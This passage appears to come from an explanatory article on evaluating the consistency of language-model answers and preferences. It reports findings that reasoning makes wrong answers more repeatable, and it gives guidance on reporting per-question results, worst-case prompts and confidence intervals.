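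Reasoning can make wrong answers more repeatable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

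Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. So a reasoning model may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to detect, and a cut-off that flags mistakes in one model may miss them in another. Mehta found a similar difference between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 per cent of its errors on tasks where it acted consistently, compared with 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

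Some of the agreement among a model's answers comes from the position of the answer rather than its content. Althoubi cites a study in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. In the same study, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time on hard science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. The data came from students' coursework, with no record of the exact model versions, so the 48 per cent figure is only a rough guide.

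*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their exam performance. Within one model, though, consistency on a topic didn't predict whether the model was vulnerable on that topic. This is a reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency score, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

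Most preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so a consistent but bad preference is harder to notice. A reward model that always favours the longer answer would pass any consistency test that doesn't change the answers' lengths. Someone has to decide separately whether the developers want that preference.

### What to report

A useful report lets readers apply their own threshold. It should contain at least the following:

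- The definition. Researchers should state whether 90 per cent refers to answers, prompts or questions, what they varied, and how many answers were invalid. Kerche and colleagues' 97 per cent for repeated queries later appeared in another study as a figure for swapped options, which a clear label might have prevented.
- The result for each question. Averages make model A and model B look identical, whereas a list of choice rates shows at once that model B never chooses honesty on a tenth of the questions.
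- The worst group of prompts, such as one wording, language or deployment context. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt strengthened or suppressed the preferences it measured.
- An interval that treats questions, not answers, as the unit. Researchers can get one by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their rewordings and runs. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling individual responses instead made the intervals about a third too narrow.
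- Results for kinds of variation that the training didn't include. If developers trained a model on paraphrases, new paraphrases test only part of what they need to know. They should also hold back something different, such as a new order, elicitation format or deployment context, and check the preference again after further training.

The worst group needs to be measured a second time, because the lowest score is usually low partly by chance. If a model has a true rate of 90 per cent under each of 20 prompts, and researchers run each prompt 50 times, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81 per cent. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to find the worst prompt and the other half to measure it.

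To support a claim about a training method, researchers also need several seeds. These requirements add work, but researchers can reduce it by repeating each question fewer times. When the within-question correlation is high, 100 questions asked twice are far more informative about new questions than 20 questions asked ten times.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to prefer honesty to tact and tests it on 20 questions, each in five wordings, for 100 answers. Instead of "consistent in 90 per cent of prompts", the developer could report: "The model chose honesty in 90 of 100 answers (95 per cent interval 74 to 97 per cent, allowing for repeated questions). It did so in 76 of 80 answers across four of the wordings, and in 14 of 20 in the fifth, which set the question inside a news article. The training data contained no news articles."
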